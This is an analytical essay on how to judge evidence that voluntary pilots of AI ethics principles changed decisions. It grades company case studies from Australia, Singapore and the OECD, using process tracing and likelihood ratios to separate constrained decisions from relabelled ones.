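# Do voluntary pilots of AI principles change decisions? How to judge the evidence from Australia, Singapore, the OECD and company reports

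## The principles and the pilots that tried them out

AI principles are short statements of values, such as fairness or accountability, that an organisation says its AI systems will respect. Governments, companies and international bodies wrote many of them in the late 2010s. *AI Principles to Practice* (2022), from the Australian think tank CEDA, dates the peak to around early 2019. Several governments then set up voluntary pilots, which are time-limited trials where organisations choose to apply principles, or a tool built on them, and report back. Much of the published evidence consists of case studies, each about a single use case, meaning one application of AI by one organisation.

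Bill Sense, a feature in the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's app, shows why such evidence is hard to interpret. It uses machine learning to find patterns in a customer's regular payments and predict when the next bills will arrive and how large they will be. The bank tested the feature against eight government principles, launched it and published an account of how it fits them. According to Finextra's *CBA puts AI ethics at centre of Bill Sense*, the bank says the feature supports privacy because it exchanges no information with billers, and fairness because it works the same way for every user, whatever their finances.

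The bank's own statement doesn't show whether the principles changed the product. Commonwealth Bank (2021) wrote that it designed Bill Sense in accordance with the national framework, and in the same release its chief decision scientist, Dan Jermyn, credited the bank's "well-established processes and governance" with helping it to apply AI safely. The privacy principle made a difference if the bank had planned to collect data from billers and dropped the idea because of it. But if nobody ever planned to collect that data, the bank would have made the same decision without the principle and only used it to describe that decision.

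### What the principles contain

Australia's industry department published the eight principles on 7 November 2019. In shortened form, Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) has:

- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: a system should do people, society and the environment some good.
- Human-centred values: respect for human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
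- Fairness: inclusive, accessible systems that do not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: respect for privacy rights, and secure data.
- Reliability and safety: a system should do what its makers intended.
- Transparency and explainability: people can find out when AI significantly affects them, or when they are dealing with one.
- Contestability: a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects a person, a group or the environment.
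- Accountability: identifiable people answer for the results, and humans can oversee the system.

Some of the eight principles are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An outsider could check whether an organisation has a complaints process or a named responsible person. But the fairness principle includes no measure of fairness, and the department says the threshold for a "significant impact" depends on context. The longer text prohibits some things, such as deception and unjustified surveillance, but no one is assigned to refuse projects that break these prohibitions.

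Data61, the data research arm of the national science agency CSIRO, produced an earlier draft in April 2019. According to Information Age's *AI ethics framework being put to the test*, its wording was more direct: systems should generate net benefits, do no harm and comply with regulation. Those requirements are closer to conditions that a project could fail than the final principles are. The final list followed more than 130 submissions and a series of roundtables.

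The final list drew criticism on the day of its launch. Paul Shetler, a former head of the federal government's digital office, told InnovationAus that the principles were a PR move made of undefined words and would have no effect on businesses. He argued that nobody will describe their own work as bad for society, so a principle that asks only for benefit to society excludes nothing. Jermyn later argued the opposite in Commonwealth Bank's *Making AI fit for purpose* (2021), saying that the principles name concepts such as fairness and explainability that developers of complex systems can overlook. On that view, even a vague principle can work by prompting a busy team to consider a question it would have skipped. Both claims are about what happens inside projects, and a pilot could in theory test them.

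Singapore put more of its effort into management practice. Its Model AI Governance Framework, launched in 2019 and revised in January 2020, rests on two guiding principles. Decisions that AI makes or assists should be explainable, transparent and fair to consumers, and AI solutions should be human-centric. IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), a release from the country's infocomm and media regulator, lists the framework's four practice areas:

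- internal governance structures and measures
- human involvement in AI-augmented decision-making
- operations management
- stakeholder interaction and communication

More than 60 organisations contributed to a self-assessment guide that helps companies compare their practices with the framework. A company can show partial alignment by pointing to a committee or a customer contact channel, without changing any AI system.

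The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019. Five of them concern values: inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. Australia committed to them that year, according to the Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). *How CommBank and industry leaders are shaping responsible AI in business*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), describes Australia's eight principles as based on the OECD set, though Data61's draft came out a month before the OECD adopted its principles.

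In 2023, through the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 countries added an 11-action code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Companies now report on the code using the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that covers topics such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. These are things an organisation does, so they are easier to report on than values. But a company can report doing all of them without showing that they changed a release.

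### The programmes and what each one tried out

Australia's company pilot began at the same time as the principles. A release from the then Minister for Industry, Science and Technology, *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, named five volunteers: National Australia Bank (NAB), Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI. By 2021 the participants put their number at six. Five years after the launch, the federal government ran a separate pilot in its own agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases* reports that 21 agencies volunteered.

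The OECD ran its pilot for the G7, with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) says the pilot started on 19 July 2024, while the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* says 9 July. In Singapore, the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, had paired 17 organisations that deploy AI with 16 specialist testing firms by May 2025. The sandbox that grew out of this pilot opened on 7 July 2025, and the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists it as ongoing.

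| Programme | Dates | Object of the trial | What the organisers asked of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian company pilot | Launch November 2019; case studies mid-2021 | Principles | Apply the eight principles to real AI systems and share the lessons |
| Singapore's Compendium of Use Cases, two volumes | 2020 (first volume in January) | A governance framework | Describe how their AI governance practices match the Model Framework |
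| OECD pilot of the Hiroshima reporting framework | July to September 2024 | A questionnaire | Respond to draft questions about the code of conduct and suggest improvements |
| Australian agency pilot | September to November 2024 | An assessment form | Complete a draft impact assessment for a use case, then answer a survey |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | February to May 2025 | Technical testing | Let an outside firm test a generative AI application |
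| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Since July 2025 | Technical testing | Bring an application for outside testing whenever they are ready |

Only the Australian company pilot tested a list of principles directly, although people often cite these programmes together as trials of responsible AI. The others tested something based on principles or developed alongside them, and success in one kind of trial is weak evidence of success in another. For example, 14 of the 20 organisations in the OECD pilot asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions, which helps whoever edits the questionnaire but has no bearing on whether the Hiroshima code ever changed a product.

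The agency pilot came closer to the principles because its form turned them into questions. The form was an impact assessment, on which a team records a project's purpose, risks and safeguards before approval. Its questions covered how officials would define and measure fairness, who would be accountable, and how people could contest a result. However, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* describes a study of the process of completing the form "rather than the content of the assessments", and agencies did not have to hand over their completed forms. The survey did include a question about whether completing the assessment had led to any changes in the project, which the other programmes' organisers are not known to have asked in these terms.

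Singapore's testing pilot was furthest from the principles. The ground rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required technical testing and ruled out a focus on process compliance. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application, which is a real strength because the evidence did not come from the company alone. But if a tester found that a hospital's chatbot invented facts and the hospital fixed it, the fix would be due to the test, and could have happened without anyone reading the principles. The rules also admitted only applications that were live or meant to go live, so the volunteers had mostly decided whether to deploy before the testing began.

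### Who writes a case study

*Case Studies in AI Ethics*, from the advisory firm IBRS, says that Telstra prepared the case study of its own experience in the Australian company pilot. *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use*, from iTnews, attributes the statements to Telstra and their publication to the federal government. Telstra therefore knew the facts and chose how to present them, while the government controlled the outlet. IBRS credits CSIRO with the pilot, but CEDA names the industry department as its overseer, which fits the minister's launch. None of these accounts mentions an outsider who compared the case study with project records, or explains what the department checked before it approved publication.

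NAB's case study concerned a pilot of facial recognition for checking customers' identities. *NAB pilots facial recognition for identity verification*, published by iTnews, quotes its description of the technology as "a fairly low-risk use of AI". That may well be right, but it is the bank's assessment of its own project, carried on a government website.

Commonwealth Bank described its part in the pilot in a July 2021 release and again in an August article for business customers. The trade publication Finextra also reported the story. The bank is the only source in all three for what happened inside the project.

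When Singapore's regulator, IMDA, issued the compendium, it wrote that the collection illustrated how the featured organisations had "effectively put in place accountable AI governance practices" and benefited from using AI. A company that had applied the framework and then cancelled its product would have fitted poorly in such a collection.

The OECD kept submissions to its pilot confidential so that participants would be candid, and four of them had raised concerns about disclosing sensitive information. But confidentiality also means that outsiders cannot check the answers. In the permanent scheme that followed, companies write the reports, which are public. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD stresses that listing a participant is not an endorsement or a certification.

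Governments and companies both benefit from these pilots. A government gets well-known names attached to a voluntary policy and practical lessons for revising it. The Australian minister wanted the trial to ensure that the principles "deliver practical benefits", and she placed it within a plan for AI to help the economy. The subtitle of IMDA's release announced that fifteen global companies had taken up the framework. Companies' gains include a say in rules that may later bind them and a public record of good conduct. NAB's chief data officer hoped to contribute to the discussion and to "deliver new and improved experiences" for customers; Telstra's looked forward to learning from the other participants. The OECD tells prospective reporters that taking part lets them demonstrate their approach to trustworthy AI, and the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and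 Communications adds that participants found internal benefits too. Singapore's organisers also wanted a viable market for outside testing, in which the testing firms have an obvious commercial interest.

A published account of a refused or withdrawn product would serve few of these purposes. But the incentives do not make the case studies false. Telstra credited the pilot with helping it to set minimum standards for AI suppliers, which it then turned into a company-wide policy. A large company would be foolish to announce a policy it did not have, so the policy probably exists. However, there is only Telstra's word that the pilot caused the policy and that the company would not have adopted it anyway.

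### What became of the Australian principles

On 21 October 2025 the Australian Government's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) replaced the principles as the country's main advice to industry. It lists six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. It formally updates the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard and condenses that standard's ten guardrails. It addresses developers as well as users of AI. The change from values to practices brings the Australian advice closer to Singapore's framework.

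The word "replaced" needs some care, however, because the Department of Industry, Science and Resources has not renounced any of the eight principles. It now describes them in the past tense, as something that "guided" businesses and governments, and writes that the new guidance "evolves" them, but elsewhere it says the guidance remains aligned with them. Commonwealth Bank has moved to its own list. Its *How can companies build trust in AI?* gives six principles, informed by the Australian and OECD sets among other things, and contestability no longer has a separate entry.

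The principles, which Australian companies were only invited to try, have gained force inside government. Under the national framework of June 2024, federal, state and territory governments use them as the basis for assuring their own use of AI. On 2 December 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released a new tool for assessing the impact of federal use cases against all eight principles. In its guidance to the tool, the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tells assessing officers to familiarise themselves with the principles. A revised policy, in force since 15 December 2025, requires each federal use case to have an impact assessment, an accountable officer and an entry in an internal register.

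## How to tell a changed decision from a described one

A team can complete a required impact assessment and still go ahead with the project exactly as planned. A reader of a case study therefore has to establish what changed, and then why. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, makes the same distinction. It describes an impact evaluation as an objective test of what changed and by how much, with an assessment of how far the intervention accounts for the change.

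### Step one: grade the reported effect

The table gives five grades, with examples from an imaginary bank that uses AI to assess loan applications.

| Grade | What the organisation reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The system already fits the principles, or the organisation plans to act later | The bank explains that its system is fair because it ignores postcodes |
| Process change | A new committee, policy, form or training course | Developers take a course on fairness |
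| Design change | An alteration to a particular system | A loan officer now reviews every refusal |
| Restriction | A limit on who may use a system, for what or from when | The bank uses the system only for small loans |
| Stop | A refused, cancelled or withdrawn project | The bank cancels the system |

Many case studies report several effects, and each needs its own grade. A vaguely described effect gets the lowest grade that fits the description. For example, "We strengthened human oversight" could mean that a person now checks a system's decisions or that the company rewrote a policy, so it counts as a process change unless the company names the system.

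The grades describe the kind of effect, not its value. Removing a feature that would have harmed thousands of people matters more than cancelling a trial that nobody wanted. A process change may also lead to valuable design changes later, but a reader can't credit those until someone identifies one.

### Step two: check the cause

Principles change a decision if it would have come out differently without them; otherwise they only describe it. Nobody can rerun the project without the principles to check, so the evidence has to come from traces the decision left.

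Evaluators call this process tracing. The UK government's *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation* recommends it for single cases that have no comparison group. The evaluator works out what evidence should exist if the proposed cause was at work and what should exist if it wasn't, then looks for both. If "hoop test" evidence is missing, the claim is probably false, but finding it adds little support. "Smoking gun" evidence strongly supports a claim if found, but its absence doesn't refute the claim.

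For AI principles, four checks cover most of what an evaluator would want to know:

1. A plan recorded before the review. A dated document shows what the team meant to build or launch before anyone applied the principles. This is a hoop test, because nobody can remove a feature that was never in the plan.
2. A principle named in the reason. Minutes or a completed assessment cite the principle as grounds for the change. A record from the time of the decision is better evidence than a case study, whose author already knows that the publisher wants to hear about principles.
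3. No other sufficient reason. The organisation would not have made the same change anyway because of the law, cost, poor performance or bad press. Outsiders find this the hardest to confirm, since the evidence sits in legal advice and budgets.
4. A change that lasted. It survived at least until the next major release. Persistence says little about cause, but it can alter the grade: if a company removes a feature and quietly restores it six months later, the effect was a delay.

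If all four checks hold, it is reasonable to conclude that the principles constrained the decision. If the records show that any of the first three fails, the principles only labelled it. If the records are missing, the answer is unknown, and assuming the principles only labelled the decision is as unfounded as taking the company's word that they changed it.

The word "sufficient" in the third check also needs care. Suppose a company drops a feature that is both expensive and unfair, but would have kept it if it had only one of those problems. In that case, the fairness principle changed the decision. But if the company would have dropped the feature for its expense alone, the principle made no difference, even if everyone involved sincerely cared about fairness.

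### An invented case: the hiring tool

Imagine a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Its product plan, dated March, includes a feature that ranks CVs and another that scores video interviews on speech and facial expression. In May a review board assesses the product against the company's AI principles. Tests show that applicants with speech impairments get lower video scores than equally qualified applicants without them. The board removes video scoring. The rest of the product launches in September, and the company publishes a case study that credits the removal to its fairness principle.

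The grade is "design change" because the product launched without one of its planned features. The March plan satisfies the first check because it gave video scoring its own budget. The board's minutes satisfy the second because they name fairness as the reason, and they record that the head of sales objected because two large customers had asked for the feature. No law in the company's market prohibited video scoring. The feature was within budget and met the company's overall accuracy target, and no journalist had written about it. Eighteen months later, the company still sells the product without it. All four checks hold, so the principle constrained the decision. The sales objection is the strongest evidence here, since a company that only attaches principles to decisions it would have made anyway has little reason to disappoint two large customers.

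In another version of this example, a regulator writes to the company in April, a month before the review, and says it will take action if video scoring goes on sale. The company's lawyers advise dropping the feature. The plan, the minutes and the launch are the same as before, and the grade is still a design change. But the third check now fails, because the company would have removed video scoring even if it had no principles. The verdict therefore changes from constraining to labelling. The published case study could be identical in both versions.

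A milder or later letter from the regulator might not change the conclusion. If the regulator had asked only for a bias audit, the company could have run the audit and kept the feature, so the fairness principle could still have determined the outcome. If the regulator had first objected in December, the principle would at least have kept the feature off the market until then.

### How much a published claim is worth

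Often a reader has no minutes or letters, only the published claim. Its weight depends on how likely the organisation would be to publish it if its principles constrain decisions, compared with how likely it would be if they only label them. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and a simple rule turns that into a new level of confidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

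The UK government's annex lists this method, Bayesian updating, as one way to assess whether a programme contributed to a result. The table shows how it works for a reader who starts out undecided, at 50%. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| What the reader finds | Probability if principles constrain | Probability if they only label | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that they constrain |
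|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We improved our processes" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | about 53% |
| A named, costly stop | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | about 91% |
| No such stop | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.72 | about 42% |

If the reader starts at even odds, the claim about processes raises the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53, and the other claim raises it to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.03), or about 0.91. The claim about processes is probably true, but it barely changes the reader's estimate because either kind of company could easily make it. As the annex puts it, evidence that "would be present in either case is less useful".

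The stop is persuasive even though most companies in the example never publish one. A company whose principles do constrain it may have had no project bad enough to cancel, or may have cancelled one and kept quiet, so the table gives it only a 0.3 probability of announcing a stop. The probability for a company that only labels is 0.03, because it would have to give up a product it could have sold or pass off an unrelated cancellation as an ethical one. Passing it off is easy when the product was failing anyway, so what the company gave up matters as much as the stop itself. If the probability for a company that only labels were 0.2, the same announcement would make the reader only 60% confident that the principles constrain the company.

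About 20 independent statements that a process had improved would be as strong evidence as one costly stop. But such statements are rarely independent, because companies in the same pilot answer the same questions and have the same reasons to look good.

The results depend on the starting point: a sceptic who begins at 20% would rise to about 22% after the claim about processes and to about 71% after the stop. According to the annex, the method is only as rigorous as the probabilities that go into it, and nobody has measured these. They are good enough to rank kinds of evidence, but not to establish how likely it is that a real company's principles constrain it.

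### The ethics-washing charge

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for principles that improve an organisation's image without binding it. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner himself argues that governments which cannot or will not regulate technology find ethics an easy substitute. He describes a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company acted. He says that when she was asked to explain the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, she blamed the British government.

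The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who made the charge, was one of 52 experts who wrote the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that he and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included citizen scoring and the automated identification of people by their faces. Metzinger says that industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the document, and it was. The final text refers to "tensions" between principles, which organisations should weigh and document.

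Companies supplied 23 of the 52 experts, and industry made up half the group when lobbying associations are included. But industry was not behind every deletion. Klöver and Fanta report that the academics Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw over a passage on long-term risks, which was cut to a footnote. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes with approval an op-ed in which Metzinger himself called the result "the best in the world on the subject".

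The loss of the red lines makes constraints harder to detect. An outsider can check whether a company broke a ban on identifying people by their faces. But if the company only has to weigh principles against each other and record the result, it can present almost any decision as the outcome of careful weighing.

Metzinger uses "ethics washing" to mean that companies take part in ethical debate to postpone or prevent regulation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) applies the term to decisions inside the company, where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shape what the company does. The two charges need different evidence, because a company could drop a feature for the sake of fairness and still use its principles to argue against a new law. The two-step procedure can test only the charge about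 decisions. Testing the charge about regulation would require lobbying records.

Munn, in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls the principles meaningless because they are too contested to apply, isolated because they sit in an industry that largely ignores ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. The success of principles in other fields is weak evidence that they will work in AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* notes that AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, but that medicine and AI development differ in significant ways.

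Wagner doesn't reject ethics altogether. He sets six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously:

- early and regular involvement of everyone with a stake
- some mechanism for independent outside oversight
- transparency about why the organisation took its decisions
- a stable list of standards, with a justification for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a replacement for fundamental or human rights
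- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law

Several of these would produce the records needed for the causal checks. Transparent reasons help with the second check, and a clear account of what the law already requires helps with the third. However, an organisation could meet all six without changing any product, so they can show whether a framework is set up well, but not whether it had any effect.

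Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against the opposite error of reducing ethics to company ethics boards and self-regulation, then dismissing it along with them. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way to question and compare policies, including self-regulation. Evidence that a list of principles changed nothing at one company is therefore evidence about that list and company.

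### If principles work early, nobody sees a stop

Defenders of principles can also reply that developers won't propose an unfair product if they know a review board will reject it. The board then has nothing to reject, and an outsider who counts rejections will wrongly conclude that the principles failed.

Competition law shows that companies can change their decisions before a regulator intervenes. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block mergers that would harm consumers. The CMA's *The deterrent effect of competition authorities’ work* points out that a perfect regime would deter every harmful merger and so have no direct impact. It cites surveys in which companies abandoned between 4% and 18% of mergers because they expected the authorities to object, and restructured a further 2% to 15%. A 2007 Deloitte survey of lawyers, which VoxEU describes, found about five mergers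 abandoned or altered for every one that the authorities blocked or modified.

The CMA cautions that the survey figures are imprecise, fairly old and based on what people told researchers, not on observed behaviour. It also has an interest in large figures, because the government sets it a target for benefits relative to costs. Its later review, *Wider benefits of competition policy and enforcement*, still concludes that deterrence is worth a multiple of direct enforcement, although precise estimates are difficult.

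The comparison is limited because companies fear the CMA for actually blocking mergers, and its direct work on mergers was worth an estimated £143 million a year to consumers. A review board that has never refused anything gives developers much less reason to hold back. Deterrence also requires developers to predict what a reviewer will reject, which is hard when a principle requires fairness without defining a threshold. Even well-meaning teams should therefore sometimes misjudge such a principle and be refused. This makes a long run of reviews with no refusals more suspicious under a vague principle than under a clear rule.

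The reply also weakens the evidence that a published stop would provide. Suppose effective principles prevent nearly all bad proposals, so that the chance of a published stop falls from the invented 0.3 to 0.05. Finding no stop would then leave an undecided reader at about 49%, as the defender wants, but finding one would raise confidence only to 62.5%, instead of 91%. A defender who dismisses the absence of stops as uninformative therefore can't treat a single stop as proof.

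Better evidence for early effects would come from records that begin before the formal review:

- dated first drafts of proposals, including those that teams later withdrew
- requests for advice from ethics staff, with the answers and what the team did next
- the mix of proposals in the years before and after the organisation adopted its principles
- confidential interviews in which developers say which ideas they dropped and why

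If the reply is right, the drafts should contain risky ideas that teams abandoned after advice that cited a principle. Such ideas should also become rarer as teams learn what the board rejects. If the mix of proposals stayed the same and nobody can name an abandoned idea, the lack of stopped projects needs another explanation. Interviews alone would be weak evidence, since most people would like to say they dropped a bad idea for a good reason. A comparison with similar teams that did not use AI principles would be stronger evidence.

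### If principles are meant to improve projects

Another defence is that principles are meant to improve projects rather than end them, so a review that adds a complaints process or removes a harmful feature has done its job. This is a fair objection to counting only stopped projects. A fairness review that improved 30 products and cancelled none could do more good than one that cancelled a single product and left the rest unchanged. Design changes and restrictions therefore have their own grades.

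But improvements are easier to relabel than stops, because developers change their products all the time. Someone who finds a bug in May and fixes it in June can later describe the fix as a commitment to reliability. The most useful record is a version history that shows the system immediately before and after the review, with a list of every change reviewers requested, including those the team turned down. The list should also show how much money, time or accuracy the team gave up for each accepted change. The principles changed a decision if the team gave up something it wanted because a reviewer cited one of them. Changes that ordinary testing had already put on the team's to-do list do not count as evidence of this.

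The defence also assumes that every project has an acceptable version. Metzinger (2019) denied this in his slides on the European guidelines, writing that there can be situations "in which no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available". An organisation can answer him by publishing how many projects it reviewed and the outcome of each. If it reviewed four simple projects and improved them all, it is unsurprising that it stopped none. But if it reviewed 400, many of them risky, and found every one fixable, it should be able to show which proposal came closest to refusal and what the team had to change to win approval.

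## Checking the Australian company case studies, 2019 to 2021

The insurer IAG was the sixth organisation in the Australian company pilot. IAG (2020) said in a release about the system it tested that it had joined the businesses testing the principles, a year after the minister named the first five. The federal government published the results in 2021 as *Case studies from our AI Ethics Principles pilot* (title as given by IBRS). The table grades the highest effect each participant reported, before checking what caused it.

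| Participant | System tested | Stage | Reported effect | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonwealth Bank | Bill Sense | In development during the pilot, live by mid-2021 | None named | Nothing |
| NAB | Face matching for identity checks | Trial finished in December 2020 | Merged ethics processes and new routes to advice | Process change |
| Telstra | Two AI systems | Unknown | Supplier standards and a wider remit for a review council | Process change |
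| IAG | Prediction of which damaged cars are write-offs | Live by November 2020 | An adjusted threshold after launch | Design change |
| Microsoft | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None possible |
| Flamingo AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None possible |

Press coverage gives too little detail to grade the last two companies, Flamingo AI and Microsoft. CMO's *CBA, NAB, Telstra sign on for AI ethics principles trial* describes Flamingo AI as a maker of AI assistant software. *Australia's digital minister avoiding legislating AI ethics and will remain voluntary framework* covers an event where Belinda Dennett, Microsoft's Australian corporate affairs director, spoke about the company's internal requirements and training. Those apply to Microsoft as a whole, not to a particular system.

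No company reported restricting or stopping a system because of the principles. This is only weak evidence against the principles, because the pilot may have included as few as five systems. If a strict reviewer refused one project in 20, five projects picked at random would all pass about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The companies also picked their own examples. *Predictive Total Loss* (Dolman, Sakai and You, 2021) describes IAG's system as one successful experiment from a series, so a failed experiment had little chance of becoming the case study.

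### Commonwealth Bank

The principles had a good chance of affecting Bill Sense because the bank was still building it. In ZDNet's *CBA turns focus on applying responsible AI following national ethics framework pilot*, Dan Jermyn said that the feature used 20 machine learning models and processed 16 billion transactions, and that the bank had considered it in light of each of the eight principles, from the first ideas to customer feedback. A review that long would have covered many decisions.

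Jermyn didn't name a decision that the pilot changed. He told ZDNet that the principles "sat really neatly" with controls the bank already had, and that privacy and transparency were central to its work long before AI. This suggests that the bank would have built much the same feature without the principles. He mentioned a new tool that helps business teams explain complex models, but he did not say it came from the pilot.

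Commonwealth Bank's own release also leaves some doubt about the timing. The bank wrote that it had "shared its insights" into how it used AI to create Bill Sense, which sounds more like a look back at finished work than a test during development. The grade is "nothing" in either case.

### NAB's face matching

NAB tried a service from OCR Labs, a Sydney company, that checks whether a customer's identity document matches photos and video of the customer. Customers who pass can open an account without visiting a branch. NAB told the government that its need for such checks grew dramatically during the Covid-19 pandemic, so the trial probably began after the bank joined the pilot in November 2019.

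The main safeguard was for failed matches. According to the case study, as quoted by iTnews, NAB set up the service to refer every request it could not verify to a banker "rather than rejecting them". This helps customers, because face matching can fail when the camera is poor, the photograph is old or the software works less well for some groups of people. With a banker as backup, the customer is delayed rather than denied the account. The safeguard does not address the opposite error, where the software accepts an impostor, because a successful match would not be referred to a banker.

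The referral rule would count as a design change if NAB had first planned to reject failed matches automatically. The bank said it "intentionally chose" not to automate the whole process, but it may never have considered doing so. It also had good reasons to involve a banker regardless of the AI principles. Turning away genuine customers loses business, and its branch staff already checked identities.

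Westpac is a possible comparison because it ran a similar trial of the OCR Labs service, under its St. George brand, but was not one of the six pilot participants. If Westpac also referred failed matches to staff, NAB would probably have done so without the principles. NAB's account would be more convincing if Westpac rejected them, but iTnews does not report what Westpac did.

The remaining changes NAB reported were to its processes. It said it had merged some of its ethics processes, raised staff awareness, created ways to monitor the technology after launch and given employees somewhere to take questions about ethical risks. These changes probably happened, but the government's principles were not the only possible cause. NAB wrote in a foreword to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights Impact Assessment Tool* (2023) that it had had its own data ethics principles since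 2019.

The order of events is uncertain too. According to NAB's foreword, the bank used the government's framework in the face-matching pilot. But in mid-2021, months after the pilot ended, iTnews reported that the technology "will be tested" against the framework. If that report was accurate, NAB applied the principles too late to influence the pilot.

### The cash machine that NAB abandoned

NAB stopped an earlier facial recognition project, though probably before the government's principles existed. In October 2018, it presented a concept for a cash machine, designed with Microsoft, that would let customers who opted in withdraw money with their face and a PIN instead of a card (NAB 2018). The next month, NAB executive Steve Day called the trial an "incredible success" and said the bank was building a steel machine to replace the polystyrene model.

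About a year later, iTnews' *NAB stops work on facial recognition ATMs* reported that the bank had dropped the project not long after Day's comments. The outlet could not verify when the work stopped, but thought it might have been up to 12 months before the article. The government did not publish even a draft of its principles until April 2019.

NAB's reason is also unknown. iTnews suggested four possibilities:

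- Financial regulators would have been hard to persuade.
- The technology may have turned out not to be ready, or may have failed an internal check such as a risk review.
- Manufacturers were starting to build facial recognition into their own machines.
- Banks were cutting back on cash machines as customers used less cash.

None of these is a list of AI principles. An internal risk review could have raised ethical objections, especially as NAB adopted its own data ethics principles in 2019, but there is no evidence that it did. The project's grade is therefore "stop" with an unknown cause, and the stop does not count as an effect of the pilot.

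### Telstra's supplier standards and review council

IBRS reports that Telstra tested two AI systems, but the effects Telstra reported concern how the whole company buys and approves AI. Its new standards require staff to ask suppliers how they built a system, what data they trained it on and whether they regularly assess it for bias. Telstra also said the pilot had helped it identify one person ultimately accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell another company's AI.

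Good questions for suppliers can stop a company from buying from one that answers them badly. At the time of the case study, iTnews reported that Telstra was still reviewing whether its suppliers met the new requirements, and did not mention any that had failed.

Telstra also widened the remit of its existing Risk Council for Data and AI to cover AI use cases. The council, which had members from across the company, now had to approve any system that informed decisions with significant effects on people. This created a decision gate, a point at which someone with authority can approve, change, delay or refuse a project. The gate could matter more than a training course, because the council can overrule a team that disagrees with it.

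However, the council's review of high-impact AI uses may predate any lessons from the pilot. *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, dates both the review and a register of all Telstra's AI use cases to 2019. The pilot began in November 2019, so Telstra had less than two months that year to learn from it. The institute's date may be imprecise, or Telstra may have expanded an existing review in 2021.

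The supplier standards are more likely to have come from the pilot. Telstra credits the pilot with them, and no source dates them earlier. But Telstra also had business reasons to want them, since it remains responsible for how the systems it buys perform. One employee told the Human Technology Institute that the company looks to risk management partly for competitive advantage. The pilot may have led Telstra to write the standards sooner or in more detail, but it is much less likely that Telstra would never have written any without the pilot.

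### IAG's write-off predictor

IAG published the most detailed account of any participant. Its system predicts whether a damaged car is a total loss (a write-off), based on what the customer says when making a claim. If the predicted probability is high enough, the customer gets a text message explaining what would happen next. An assessor still makes the decision about the car.

The team had to choose how likely a write-off had to be before a customer was warned. A low threshold would warn more people whose cars were write-offs, but would also alarm more people whose cars could be repaired. Dolman and colleagues, who worked on the project at IAG, write that they judged a false alarm to be the greater harm and set the threshold at 0.85. At that level, about 90% of the warnings were correct. If that rate held, around 500 of the first 5,000 people to receive a message got it in error, although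 IAG reported no significant complaints about false alarms.

IAG documented this trade-off, in which it gave up some useful warnings to avoid harm, but its two accounts connect the decision to different principles. The 2020 release lists the cautious threshold under reliability and safety, while the 2021 paper explains it under fairness. This discrepancy suggests that the team weighed the harms first and matched the result to the government's list afterwards, although one decision can serve two principles. IAG already had its own AI ethics process, and the paper describes the pilot as complementing it.

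The team calls it a critical design decision that the system only informs customers and never decides a claim. According to the paper, the model was also not accurate enough to decide claims by itself. An insurer that wrote off repairable cars would lose money, so IAG could well have made the same choice without any principles. The limit applied only to the first use of the model. By 2021 the team had built prototypes that used it elsewhere in claims handling.

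The "design change" in the table is less significant. The model became slightly less accurate soon after launch, so IAG adjusted the threshold to restore the proportion of correct warnings. The paper presents this as a success for reliability and accountability, but any competent team monitoring its model would have done the same.

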